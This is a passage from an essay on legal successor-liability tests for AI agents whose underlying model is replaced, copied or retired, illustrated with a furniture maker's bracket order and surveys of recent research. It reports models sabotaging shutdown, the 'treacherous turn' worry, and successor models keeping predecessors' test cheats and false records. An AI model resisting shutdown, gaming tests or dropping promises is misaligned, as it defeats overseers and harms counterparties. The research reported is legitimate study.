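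Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, question whether weights are the right thing to preserve. One of Anthropic's reasons for preserving them was that models in tests sometimes try to avoid shutdown, and a model that expects to be preserved might resist less. Arbel and colleagues point out that this works only if what is preserved shares the goals of the AI facing shutdown. If those goals also depend on the agent's memory and instructions, preserving the weights won't be enough.

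Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some models resisted shutdown more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer from this that at least some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The effect of the wording was fairly small, and a different prompt might produce a different result, so the evidence for this inference is weak.

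### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of AI identity into two parts. Thin identity connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity picks out an AI agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize it and expect its behavior to change.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both because the people who use AI agents can't supervise every decision. If a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, the law can punish the employee as well as Walmart. To penalize an AI, the law has to find the right target. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, the law has to punish both to deter them. AI agents are harder to separate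 than twins because they can copy themselves, work in groups with models from other developers, and disappear once a task is done.

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. People would own it, and a public record would identify them, but AIs would run it. Authority would work like this:

1. When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager receives a private key, a secret code that it uses to sign for the A-corp.
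2. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. One might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
3. A national registry holds the matching public keys and the limits on each agent's authority, so a seller can check in less than a second whether the agent may make a purchase.
4. Any action signed with a valid key or token is the A-corp's own action. It can't object afterward that one of its AIs misused the authority it had.

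The contracts belong to the A-corp, so they survive the replacement of every model inside it, just as an ordinary company's contracts survive a complete change of staff.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect courts to work out which AIs share goals. Any AI manager needs money and computing power, so it has a reason to give broad authority only to AIs that would use them as it would. Suppose one instance of Claude is booking a user's flight to Istanbul, and another wants to send the same user to Copenhagen. The first might let the second look up cars to the airport but not spend money. A-corps that hand out keys carelessly will run out of money, so those that survive will tend to have consistent goals.

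The proposed solution to thin identity is convincing because it relies on tools that already work, such as company registries and the certificates that browsers check. The proposed solution to thick identity is a prediction based on how ordinary companies compete. Competition does eliminate badly run companies, but often only after they have stopped paying their creditors.

An A-corp could even leave the bracket supplier worse off. If the furniture maker had run its purchasing agent through an A-corp with $10,000 in assets, the contract would clearly have survived the change of model, but the supplier might have collected only $10,000 of the $36,000 it lost. Without the A-corp, it could have sued the furniture maker for the full $36,000.

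Arbel and colleagues answer concerns about limited liability by noting that owners would still lose their stake. Courts could also hold owners personally liable if they underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud, and lawmakers could remove limited liability if it worked badly. Agency law might help the supplier too, because it can bind a person who authorizes an A-corp to negotiate on their behalf.

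Another objection is that penalties can't deter AIs because AIs have no desires or fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that only behavior matters. Agents already change their plans when a tool fails or a method costs too much, and losing assets would be another obstacle to their goals. This is a good reply for capable agents that know about the penalty. It is weaker for an agent that obeys the law only until it can safely ignore it. Arbel and colleagues list this "treacherous turn" among the objections to their proposal.

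Avoiding a debt doesn't take many subsidiaries, and Georgia-Pacific needed only one to hold its asbestos claims. Proponents of A-corps doubt that AIs would create a new one for every instance, because registration and funding cost money and AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. That doesn't rule out an AI creating one A-corp to avoid a debt.

LoPucki, who proposed making whoever controls a company liable for its wrongs, has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because he thinks criminals would benefit most from it. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would make AI actions traceable to named owners. They concede that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car can't check its credentials beforehand, and some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity. They would eventually require AI agents to register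 and businesses to check them.

### Memory and the right to continue

Engineers also have to decide what must stay the same when they move a running agent to another model or computer. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines the agent as P = (I, M, B), where I is its identity record, M is its memory and unfinished work, and B is its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the software that runs it, the computer and the chat accounts are all replaceable. In an ordinary move, I and B keep the same version, and M continues from its earlier history.

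These conditions aren't enough when someone copies the files to two servers, because both copies have the same name and memories. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a rule about authority. The old installation stops taking work and saves its state. The new one checks that state and receives a higher authority number, after which the system rejects work done under the old number. Only one copy can hold this authority, much as only one state could keep the Soviet Union's seat at the United Nations, and any other copy is a replica or a descendant.

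Commitments and pending work enter the agent's memory, M, only if its rules save them. If the purchasing agent agreed to the bracket order in a chat and never recorded it, a move could satisfy every condition and still lose the promise.

Zhao and Zhao tested the idea with their own open-source software. They moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then changed it from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity record, memory, code version and 22 earlier task numbers. In another test, agents passed a calculation from Codex to a system called Muse and back. All five round trips worked on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. In a further run, the researchers killed a process midway. The task resumed from its saved state, and the system rejected a late reply to the earlier request.

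These were small tests. People supervised the Muse runs, the calculations were simple, and the established agent had no unfinished task when it moved. The tests show that records can survive a change of model, but not that the new model will behave like the old one. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their safeguards wouldn't stop a copy that had its own working passwords.

### A signed contract instead of weights

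Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governable Individuals* that the usual ways to identify an AI system fail for robots that keep learning after delivery. A hash of the weights, a short code computed from them that changes whenever they do, is out of date after the first update. A name stays the same whatever happens to the weights. Behavioral tests can detect only the differences they test for. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to a 24-question test, so the test could not have detected a switch between them.

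Qin and colleagues instead compute the hash from a contract that covers the robot's purpose, prohibitions, authority, skills, memory format, permitted bodies, update rights and audits. Any learning within those limits leaves the hash unchanged. Giving the robot more authority, a new body or a new model supplier requires the operator's signature and changes the hash, which goes on a public record. This resembles a company amending its charter, since the robot remains the same individual and the change is documented.

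Software checks the effects of each action the robot proposes and blocks any that the contract doesn't allow. The researchers tried 32 ways to get around such checks. Checking only an action's name let 75 percent of the attacks through, and two better methods let through 50 and 25 percent. A program that traced what each action touched stopped all 32 attacks, but that result is less impressive than it sounds because some of the attacks existed before the program did. Qin and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably check the effects of every possible action, and that they know of no test of the whole scheme over a robot's life.

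The contract sets out what the robot may do but not what it owes to outsiders. A promise to a supplier would appear, at most, in the audit history.

### Three ways to change the purchasing agent

The furniture maker could keep its order records and replace the agent's model, either with a version the same developer had fine-tuned from the old one or with a competitor's unrelated model. It could also keep the old model and erase the records. The table shows whether each approach would treat the result as the same model or agent.

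| Approach | Fine-tuned version | Unrelated model | Same model, records erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act guidelines | Same model | Different model | Same model |
| Product Liability Directive | Same product, unless the change is substantial | Same product, unless the change is substantial | Same product, unless the change is substantial |
| Anthropic's approach to preservation | Different weights | Different weights | Same weights |
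| A-corp | Same A-corp | Same A-corp | Same A-corp |
| Runtime-independent agent | Same agent | Same agent | Continuity broken, unless someone authorized the change |
| Governable individual | Same individual | Same individual, but needs a signature and a new hash | Same individual, if the deletion is signed and logged |

### Does the agent still act on what it remembers?

An agent can have all the right records and not use them. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), from the same researchers as the runtime-independent agents, describes a benchmark for this problem. Each agent received a file with its name, the "parent" identity it descended from, its mission, its values, the way it should address its human collaborator, and rules for changing any of these. Combining 16 invented identities, 32 tests and three versions of GPT-5.6 produced 1,536 answers. The tests covered whether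 agents could recall facts about themselves, combine those facts, apply their values to new situations and reject false claims.

When asked directly for the parent identity, the agents gave it in all 48 cases. When asked for a four-sentence self-description that included where they came from, they named the parent in only 1 of 48 answers, although 42 used the right form of address. In a follow-up with eight identities, the researchers asked explicitly for the missing details. Seven of the eight descriptions then included the name, the parent and the form of address, compared with none when the question was vaguer. Some of the original drop may reflect that vagueness, since "where you come from" is an odd way to ask for a parent identity.

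The benchmark's overall scores are less reliable than these counts because they depend on which AI model graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 separately graded half of the answers and gave the same grade only 48 percent of the time. Claude's average grade was 12.5 percentage points lower. By Astra's grades, the agents scored between 53 and 70 percent on resisting false claims about themselves. Scores that low would be a problem for an agent that handles contracts, since a supplier could invent an old promise and the agent might believe it.

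The researchers collected only one answer per test from each combination of identity and model, and they never replaced the model inside a running agent. Their results still suggest that the furniture maker couldn't check a new model just by asking it about the bracket order, because the agent could describe the deal correctly and still not keep it.

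## Which legal tests could bind a successor AI model?

Two of the seven tests, mere continuation and the EU rule that obligations follow the economic entity, would bind a new model to its predecessor's promises while the same operator keeps running the agent. Mere continuation depends on who controls the agent and the EU rule on what continues after the change, so neither depends much on how the new model was built. The other five would bind the new model only to consult the counterparty, only to certain promises, only if someone agrees, or not at all. If a different operator takes over the agent, mere continuation usually no longer binds the new model, but the EU rule still can.

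Courts and governments developed these tests for companies, workers and states, so they apply to AI only by analogy, and a judge dealing with an AI agent might follow none of them. Shkrob designed his framework for legal lineages as well as AI ones. In his terms, each test is a recognition criterion, a rule for deciding which later versions inherit something from the original. He also distinguishes what people want to carry forward from the feature they track in its place. The bracket supplier, for example, wants its monthly orders, but it might track the agent's name, weights or records instead.

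The furniture maker's agent could change in six ways:

- **Silent update.** The developer changes the model behind the same name without telling customers.
- **Fine-tuned version.** The developer trains the old model's weights further and releases the result as a new version.
- **Distilled model.** The furniture maker switches to a smaller, cheaper model that learned to imitate the old one.
- **New model, same developer.** The furniture maker switches to a model that the developer pretrained from scratch.
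- **Another vendor's model.** The furniture maker installs a competitor's unrelated model but keeps the agent's software, records and tools.
- **New operator.** The furniture maker sells its business to a larger company, Norwood, which runs the same agent with the same model and records.

In each case, the bracket order has nine months left and costs the buyer $36,000 more than the market price. Suppose also that the supplier emailed the agent confidential drawings of a new bracket, and the agent promised to use them only for this order.

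### The operator already owes the order

In the first five cases, the supplier can sue the furniture maker. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that when an agent has authority to make a contract and discloses whom it represents, the contract is between that person or company and the outsider. Even an agent without actual authority can bind the company if its title, email signature and purchase orders give outsiders good reason to rely on it. If companies could keep their agents' good deals and disown the bad ones, outsiders would avoid dealing with agents.

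An agent's authority has limits, though. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that was supposed to arrange contacts at Davos and agreed to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The paper argues that a general request for meetings should not authorize such a commitment. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The furniture maker cannot argue that its agent lacked authority, because it let the agent place orders without approval.

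The operator's liability resolves fewer questions when another company takes over the agent or the operator has no money. Engineers also can't tell from it which old promises to show the new model. The table applies the seven tests to these questions. "Yes" means the successor takes on the bracket order. In the first five columns, the furniture maker owes the order regardless of the entry.

| Test | Silent update | Fine-tuned version | Distilled model | New model, same developer | Another vendor's model | New operator |
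|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express assumption | Unlikely, since nobody knows to accept | If the operator accepts | If the operator accepts | If the operator accepts | If the operator accepts | If Norwood accepts |
| Mere continuation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless the owners are the same |
| Product line and goodwill | No | No | No | No | No | Arguably, if it keeps the name and the furniture maker is gone |
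| Substantial continuity | Must consult the supplier | Must consult the supplier | Must consult, if the work stays much the same | Must consult, if the work stays much the same | Must consult, if the work stays much the same | Must consult, if the work stays much the same |
| Obligations follow the economic entity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the records and tools stay | Yes, if the records and tools stay | Yes, if the records and tools move |
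| Duty follows the resource | Drawings only | Drawings only | Drawings only | Drawings only, if it has the records | Drawings only, if it has the records | Drawings only |
| Clean slate with opting in | No, unless both sides agree | No, unless both sides agree | No, unless both sides agree | No, unless both sides agree | No, unless both sides agree | No, unless both sides agree |

### Express assumption

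The evidence for express assumption is an acceptance by someone who can speak for the successor, such as a line in Norwood's purchase agreement or an April email confirming the price of $2.00. The supplier will have the email to check, but it may never see the purchase agreement. The test mostly errs by releasing successors that keep quiet, like the new model in the original example, which stopped ordering without anyone accepting anything.

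An operator can also accept old promises in general by telling the new model to keep every promise in the agent's records. The model may or may not follow that instruction. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this kind of compliance in a simulated office chat.

In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. Somebody then cancels the request, and later the condition comes true. Only Alice, a person she has named to decide, or someone the operator's policy authorizes can release the assistant from its promise. Alice's manager can't do it just by outranking her. If a colleague reports that Alice no longer needs the room, the assistant should ask Alice.

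The researchers combined 15 situations with two operator policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of promise and three wordings, which made 1,440 episodes. Only one of the policies stated who could cancel. They used 360 episodes to tune their prompts and reported results on the other 1,080. They wrote the promise into the chat themselves, so none of the six models had composed the promise it was tested on. A replacement model is in the same position, although the study never replaced a model midway.

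Without a stated policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69 percent of runs after Alice had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then lost track of it. Larger models kept track of the cancellation but followed instructions from people with no authority over the promise. When a colleague without that authority cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol in 83 percent. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in 67 to 100 percent of runs.

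Some models also forgot promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 64 percent of runs, partly because one kind of task left out the text that the assistant had to post.

The researchers then gave five of the models a ledger, in which they recorded each promise and any change to it. The table shows the percentage of episodes each model handled correctly.

| Model | No help | Policy only | Ledger only | Policy and ledger |
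|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 29 | 49 | 43 | 83 |

The ledger helped little on its own because the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42 to 85 percent of runs, though it did stop most of them from carrying out cancelled promises. The researchers also supplied a different record, which listed only the open promise and the people entitled to decide on it. With that record, three of the models carried out cancelled promises more often. Gemma's rate rose from 53 to 74 percent because the record still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it.

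These results come from scripted chats in English, mostly with one run per episode and with the models' extended reasoning turned off. They are still good evidence that telling a model to keep its predecessor's promises isn't enough. A useful record of promises would contain:

- the person or company owed the promise, and anyone else who may release it
- the exact terms, including quantity, price, dates and conditions
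- the status, such as open, released, done or on hold
- who last changed the status, when, and on what authority
- who authorized the agent to make the promise, and up to what amount
- the original messages

The original messages matter because summaries lose facts. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small models on writing and reading memories of 48 invented histories. The Qwen model answered 47 percent of questions correctly from its own free-form notes, but only 34 percent from the Llama model's. Records with fixed fields transferred almost perfectly in both directions, although the researchers had designed the fields for this kind of history. Rewriting the notes without the original history did not restore 90 percent of the new model's performance in any of the 48 cases. With the original history, one of the two models reached that level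 in 34 cases.

The agent also has to create the record. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise anchored only if the agent uses a tool in the same turn to make it real, such as by scheduling a task or saving the promise to memory. If the old model only told the supplier that it would keep ordering, a new model may find no record of the promise.

### Mere continuation

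In company law, a buyer is a mere continuation of the seller if it has the same owners and directors and only one company is left. The nearest equivalent test for an agent is whether the same operator instructs both models and the old one stops doing the job. By that test, the first five replacements are mere continuations, including the one that uses another vendor's model.

The supplier can check the name of the company on its purchase orders, but it can't inspect a model's weights. A test that compared weights would also treat a competitor's model as a different party and a fine-tuned version as the same party, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behavior drastically.

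A successor liability test works for an AI agent if it follows control of the property the agent manages. Courts developed successor liability largely because sellers put property beyond their creditors' reach. A model owns no property to move, which is a good reason not to treat it as the debtor. But the agent controls a budget, supplier accounts and order records that belong to the furniture maker, and all of these stay in place when the model changes.

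The mere continuation test is too narrow when the operator changes. Norwood, the new operator, has different owners from the old one, so it isn't a mere continuation, even though its agent runs on the same weights and sends the supplier the same emails from the same address.

### Product line and goodwill

California's product-line theory rests partly on the buyer's benefit from the old maker's reputation, and an agent can have a reputation too. If it has paid its bills on time for years, suppliers may offer it better terms, and Norwood would benefit from those terms by keeping the agent's name. Suppliers can easily check the name and address.

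The test adds nothing in the first five cases, because it requires a lost remedy and the furniture maker is still there to pay. It could matter if the furniture maker dissolved after selling to Norwood, but a court would still have to stretch it a long way to cover a broken supply contract. The test covers defective products, and the California Court of Appeal refused to extend it even to careless engineering work, which is closer to a defective product than a broken contract is.

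The test is also easy to avoid, since Norwood could rename the agent before the next order.

### Substantial continuity

For an agent, substantial continuity would mean doing much the same job as its predecessor, with the same suppliers, tools and instructions. In American labor law, a new employer that meets the test usually has to bargain with the union but doesn't have to honor the old contract. By analogy, the new model would have to raise the bracket order with the supplier before it stopped buying. The supplier could then offer $1.80, which would split the $36,000 evenly.

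A supplier can't see when the model behind an AI agent changes, so it won't know when to complain. In *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB*, the union's early request to bargain remained in effect months later. Under a similar rule, one reminder about an order would remain in effect for every later version of the agent.

Labor law also looks at continuity from the workers' side, which suggests asking whether the supplier would think it was dealing with the same agent. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes a theory of how people judge whether a robot they know well is still the same one after it changes. In this theory, they consider how they recognize the robot, how it usually behaves and what history they share, and they give some of this evidence much more weight than the rest. Nobody has tested the theory on long relationships with robots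 or on suppliers, who probably care most about the history of orders.

Similar behavior is weak evidence, because the agent's records can produce it. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched the model inside agents that were shopping, planning trips or searching the web, and passed on the old model's history. They measured how far each habit of the new model moved toward the old one's:

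shift = (new model with inherited history − new model with its own history) ÷ (old model − new model with its own history)

If the old model's search queries average 10 words, and the new model's average 4 without the old model's history and 7 with it, the shift is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4), or 0.5. A shift of 1 means the new model has fully adopted the old model's habit.

In the shopping tasks, after the larger of two Qwen models inherited the smaller one's history, it mentioned its budget and checked its work nearly as rarely as the smaller model did. Habits also passed between a Qwen model and a Gemma model from a different developer. Replacing the history with summaries reduced the effect. A model can therefore resemble an unrelated predecessor, and an operator can weaken the resemblance by editing the history it passes on. A legal test based on similar behavior would reward operators for passing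 on less of that history.

Inherited duties need not discourage safer upgrades. Suppose the furniture maker learns that outsiders can trick the old model into revealing its price limits. It owes the supplier the same amount whether or not it replaces the model, so the order gives it no reason to delay the upgrade. A promise about the model itself could discourage an upgrade, for example a promise that this exact version will check a customer's designs for two years. In that case, the operator should be able to retire the model and pay for the breach.

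The worry is also reasonable for Norwood, which might be willing to take over and repair a badly run agent if it didn't inherit hundreds of bad deals. A duty to consult discourages such rescues less than a duty to perform does, but it also gives the supplier less protection.

### Obligations follow the economic entity

Under the EU's rule for workers, the contract moves with an organized activity that keeps its identity. Applied strictly, the rule requires a change of employer, so it would cover only the sale to Norwood. But its identity test can also be applied to the agent, which includes more than a model. The purchasing agent keeps its records, tools, accounts and task in every version of the example, so under this test the order continues at $2.00 and Norwood inherits it on the day of the sale.

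The evidence is a list of what moved, and the supplier sees only part of it, such as the email address and the people who approve invoices. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and proposes a register of who holds each one. With such a register, the supplier could learn that Norwood now holds the order records.

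The rule works less well for an agent with few records and tools, where the model does nearly everything. Such an agent resembles a cleaning firm, whose identity depends on its staff. Replacing the model could end the agent's identity, so a new operator could avoid the old promises by leaving the model and the records behind. When the promises do transfer, the supplier gets a new debtor without agreeing to one. National law can keep the old employer liable alongside the new one, and it would make sense to keep the old operator liable in the same way.

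### Duty follows the resource

Some treaties bind a new state because they are tied to a particular river or boundary. The bracket order has no such tie, since the supplier can make the brackets anywhere and sell them to anyone. So under this test, the order does not bind any later model or operator.

The promise about the drawings is different because it concerns particular files, and it would be worthless if it bound only the model that made it. It should bind any model or operator that receives the files, including Norwood. If a developer had fine-tuned the old model on the agent's emails, the weights might also retain some of the drawings' contents. In that case, the duty would also apply to later versions built from those weights.

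*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a rule based on lineage for models that infringe copyright. A later model would inherit the taint if it started from the infringing model's weights, was distilled from that model or absorbed its parameters in a merger of models. Fine-tuning a lawfully trained model on properly licensed company data would ordinarily not pass anything on. The rule is not existing law. Tracing a model's lineage makes sense for a duty about content, because the content may have passed to the later model, but not for a duty to buy brackets.

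A supplier would find it very hard to check either the files or the weights. Licenses are also supposed to travel with data and models, but they often fail to. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) describes a model with a permissive license that listed 21 training datasets. Nine of them had no declared license, and three had licenses requiring anything built from them to keep the same terms. The paper also cites a finding that 65 percent of models and about 75 percent of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no recognizable license label. The supplier's best protection is to mark the drawings themselves and keep a copy of the promise.

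The test could also bind too many models. If one drawing among billions of training documents were enough, every later version would owe a duty its developer had never heard of.

### Clean slate with opting in

The clean-slate rule protects a successor that had no say in the old promises. Norwood fits that description, at least if it couldn't have found the order before buying the business, but the furniture maker chose both models and let the old one make the deal. If the rule applied to every change of model, the supplier would lose $36,000 because of a decision it never heard about.

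New states opt in to treaties among many countries by sending a notice, but a treaty between two states continues only if both agree. Norwood could likewise announce that it will keep the furniture maker's published promise to pay all its suppliers within 30 days. The bracket order would continue only if the supplier also agreed. A notice and an agreement are both easy to check, which is the rule's main advantage.

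The best argument for a clean slate is that some promises should not be kept. Suppose the old model had also agreed with a rival furniture maker's agent that neither would pay more than $1.70 for brackets. A new model that honored everything in its records would continue an illegal price-fixing deal. Erasing the records would end the deal but also erase the legitimate order. A better rule comes from the Tinoco arbitration, in which Costa Rica inherited the old government's defenses along with its debts. A successor should take on only the promises that would have bound its predecessor, so an illegal agreement would bind neither the old model nor any successor.

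Somebody has to remove such agreements from the records before the handover, because a new model can't be trusted to do it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a coding test, gone along with misconduct or written a false record. Leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic handled 81 percent of these takeovers properly, compared with 97 percent when they did the same tasks from the start. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code.

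In many cases, the new model pointed out the cheat and kept it anyway. In a small follow-up, the researchers showed models exactly what their predecessor had changed. An altered test file then survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code written to fool a test survived in 16 of 24, down from 22. None of these tasks involved price fixing, but the results suggest that a new model may recognize a bad arrangement and still leave it in place.

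### Does the price argument work when nothing is sold?

When a business is sold, a buyer that expects to inherit claims pays less, so the seller bears the cost of those claims. When the furniture maker replaces its own model, there is no sale price to reduce. But if it still owes the order, it pays the $36,000 itself, so it already has a reason to be careful.

Suppose the furniture maker would spend $5,000 to test and install a new model that would save it $2,000, apart from any effect on the bracket order. Replacing the old model would lose $3,000, so the furniture maker should keep it. But if the replacement also cancels the bracket order, the furniture maker gains $33,000. A rule that ends promises with the model would therefore give operators a financial reason to discard models that work.

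The price argument holds for Norwood as long as the records are complete. If Norwood inherits the order and can see it, it will offer $36,000 less for the business. If the order exists only in an unsaved chat, Norwood will either pay too much or offer less for every business that uses an AI agent because it can't tell which ones have hidden promises. A complete record therefore helps an honest seller as well as the supplier.

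Liability for dropped orders could also affect how much an operator would pay a developer for a model. Suppose the furniture maker has 20 open orders and would owe $5,000 in damages for each one that its agent wrongly dropped. A model that dropped 30 percent of them would cost it $30,000, and one that dropped 5 percent would cost it $5,000. The furniture maker should be willing to pay up to $25,000 more for the second model, which gives developers a reason to build models that keep inherited promises. This works only if the furniture maker is liable for dropped orders and can measure how often each model drops them. The rates that Wei and colleagues found come from a scripted office chat, so the furniture maker would have to test the models on its own orders.

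## Who is bound when an AI model is copied, split or swapped to escape a promise?

The operator is usually bound, however many models it has copied or retired, because it made the promise. The question is harder when the copies end up with different owners, or when the company that made the promise has lost its money or its staff.

### Two copies and no way to choose between them

Suppose the furniture maker lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 a month, then replaces it with two copies that have the same weights and records and run on separate servers. If both use the permission, they can spend $40,000 a month, so someone has to decide which copy holds it.

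Comparing the copies won't help, and Shkrob proves a general version of this point. His diagram of a system's versions and the modifications between them also tracks characteristics that somebody wants to follow, such as honesty, a legal duty or a permission. For each modification, a list shows which characteristics of the new version descend from those of the old one. Over a series of modifications, a characteristic has one of three fates:

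- **Dead.** At some step it has no descendant, and no later step in that history can bring it back.
- **Preserved.** It has exactly one descendant at every step.
- **Diluted.** It always has at least one descendant, but at some step it has several.

"Diluted" does not mean weaker. Both copies may be as honest as the original, but the history no longer points to a single successor.

Suppose a rule uses only this diagram of versions and steps and ignores the labels people have given the copies. If swapping the two copies would leave the diagram unchanged, the rule must give the same result for both. Shkrob's mathematical example is the equation x² + 1 = 0, which has two complex solutions, i and −i. Swapping i and −i everywhere leaves complex arithmetic unchanged, so the arithmetic alone can't determine which of them is "the" square root of −1.

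A rule could still let both copies inherit the permission, or neither, so this result prevents a decision only if exactly one copy must inherit. Shkrob treats that requirement as a separate premise because it depends on what people want from the arrangement. The premise is sensible for a spending limit. Making three identical copies wouldn't help, but if the diagram shows that one of the three is the original, a rule can pick that one because neither of the others matches it.

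Otherwise the choice has to come from outside. The furniture maker could add a detail to the diagram, such as which copy passed a security test. That would break the tie but not explain why the test should matter. It could shut one copy down. Or it could adopt a rule that relies on an outside fact, such as giving the permission to the copy named in the deployment record. Zhao and Zhao's authority numbers work this way. Qin and colleagues also look outside the model when they write that "identity attaches to the commitment, not to the weights". But unless the signed contract names a particular robot, two robots with the same contract have the same identity, so the contract alone doesn't distinguish the copies.

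Shkrob's theorem is narrow, and he admits that it follows directly from his definition of a rule based on structure. The framework takes the lists of descendants as given instead of working them out from the models. An exact tie requires the copies to have matching futures in the diagram, so it may disappear once the operator fine-tunes one of them. The three fates cover one characteristic turning into several, but not several merging into one, as when developers combine two models' weights. The theorem is still useful against the claim that technical history alone can show which of two identical copies really made a promise.

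### One promise, three copies

When one party splits into several, the law can make each successor liable for the whole obligation, as Texas does with debts that a company's division plan leaves out. It can divide the obligation among them, as Yugoslavia's successors did with some of its debts. Or it can treat one successor as the original party and the others as new, as most states did with Russia after the Soviet Union broke up.

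Suppose the purchasing agent has promised to keep the supplier's drawings secret and to pay $100 for a sample. The furniture maker then makes three copies of the agent, keeps one, and transfers the other two to separate companies.

| Rule | Keep the drawings secret | Pay $100 once |
|---|---|---|
| Bind every copy's owner in full | Works | The supplier could collect $300, unless one payment ends the debt |
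| Divide the duty | Makes no sense | Each owes $33.33, and the supplier loses a third if one can't pay |
| Recognize one continuator | The other two may reveal the drawings | The supplier gets $100 if that owner has the money |

A promise of secrecy is easy to apply to several companies because each can keep the secret without making it harder for the others. All of them have to be bound, since a single leak defeats the purpose of the promise.

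The best rule for sharing the payment lets the supplier collect the $100 from any of the three companies and ends the debt once one of them has paid it. Whoever paid can then recover $33.33 from each of the others. The companies that took the copies bear the risk that one of them is broke, rather than the supplier, who had no say in the copying. Recognizing one continuator is much riskier if the furniture maker gets to choose, because it could pick the company least able to pay.

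Some promises set limits, and copying the agent can break them even if each copy stays within the limit. If the agent promised to send the supplier at most five messages a day, three copies could each send five, or fifteen in total, so the copies have to share one count.

If the furniture maker keeps all three copies, the legal problem disappears, because the company owes secrecy and a single $100 payment. But each copy might still find the unpaid bill in the records and pay it, or each might assume that another copy already had. The operator can prevent both mistakes with a shared record that a copy must update before it pays.

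Records matter even more when copies cause harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in models from other companies. Months later the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Holding one copy responsible would be useless here, but starting with whoever ran the agents would at least give investigators somebody to question.

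### Retiring the model that made the promise

An operator can't cancel its own contract by retiring a model, but it can make the contract harder to enforce. The supplier might accept the excuse that the old system is gone, or the operator might move the money along with the work.

Suppose the furniture maker had run its purchasing agent through a subsidiary, which agreed to the bracket order and holds $60,000. The market price falls, and the supplier asks whether the orders will continue. The next week the furniture maker sets up a second subsidiary with a new model, transfers $58,000 and the supplier list to it for nothing in return, and retires the old model. The first subsidiary is still bound by the order, but it has only $2,000 to cover the supplier's loss of $36,000.

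The transfer clearly has four of the badges of fraud: it went to a related company, it took nearly everything the first subsidiary had, it brought nothing in return, and it left that subsidiary unable to pay its debts. Concealment may be a fifth if the new agent writes from the old agent's email address. The supplier would have a good chance of recovering money from the second subsidiary, and could also argue that the second subsidiary is a mere continuation of the first. Neither claim depends on how the two models are related.

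The change of model is weak evidence by itself, because companies upgrade for good reasons and developers withdraw old models. The badges concern property, so a court would have to look for similar warning signs in the change of model:

- The change came just after a complaint or a fall in prices, although the new model had been available for months.
- The new model received the suppliers' discounts and contact details but not the open orders.
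- The operator said it had retired the old model but kept using it for other work.
- Nobody tested the new model or recorded a reason for the change.

Selective records are the strongest of these signs. An operator making an ordinary upgrade has no reason to keep suppliers' offers but lose the agent's promises to them. A careless operator could still lose a promise that the old model never saved, so a court should look at many promises together. If all the missing promises were expensive and all the surviving ones were profitable, the loss is unlikely to be an accident.

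Ordinary fraud also requires intent. If the operator lets an agent choose or configure its own replacement, the agent might leave burdensome promises behind without any person deciding this. Fraudulent transfer law can partly deal with this, because some of its rules don't depend on intent.

### What models choose for their successors

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what models choose when they can shape a successor. They fine-tuned five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in five ways each. Each version of a model learned a different meaning of "I": its weights, its current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training examples for each version described what the model was and when it would end, but contained no wishes or intentions.

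The researchers then gave the 25 trained versions and the five original models a series of hypothetical choices. The table shows average results across the five models, in percent.

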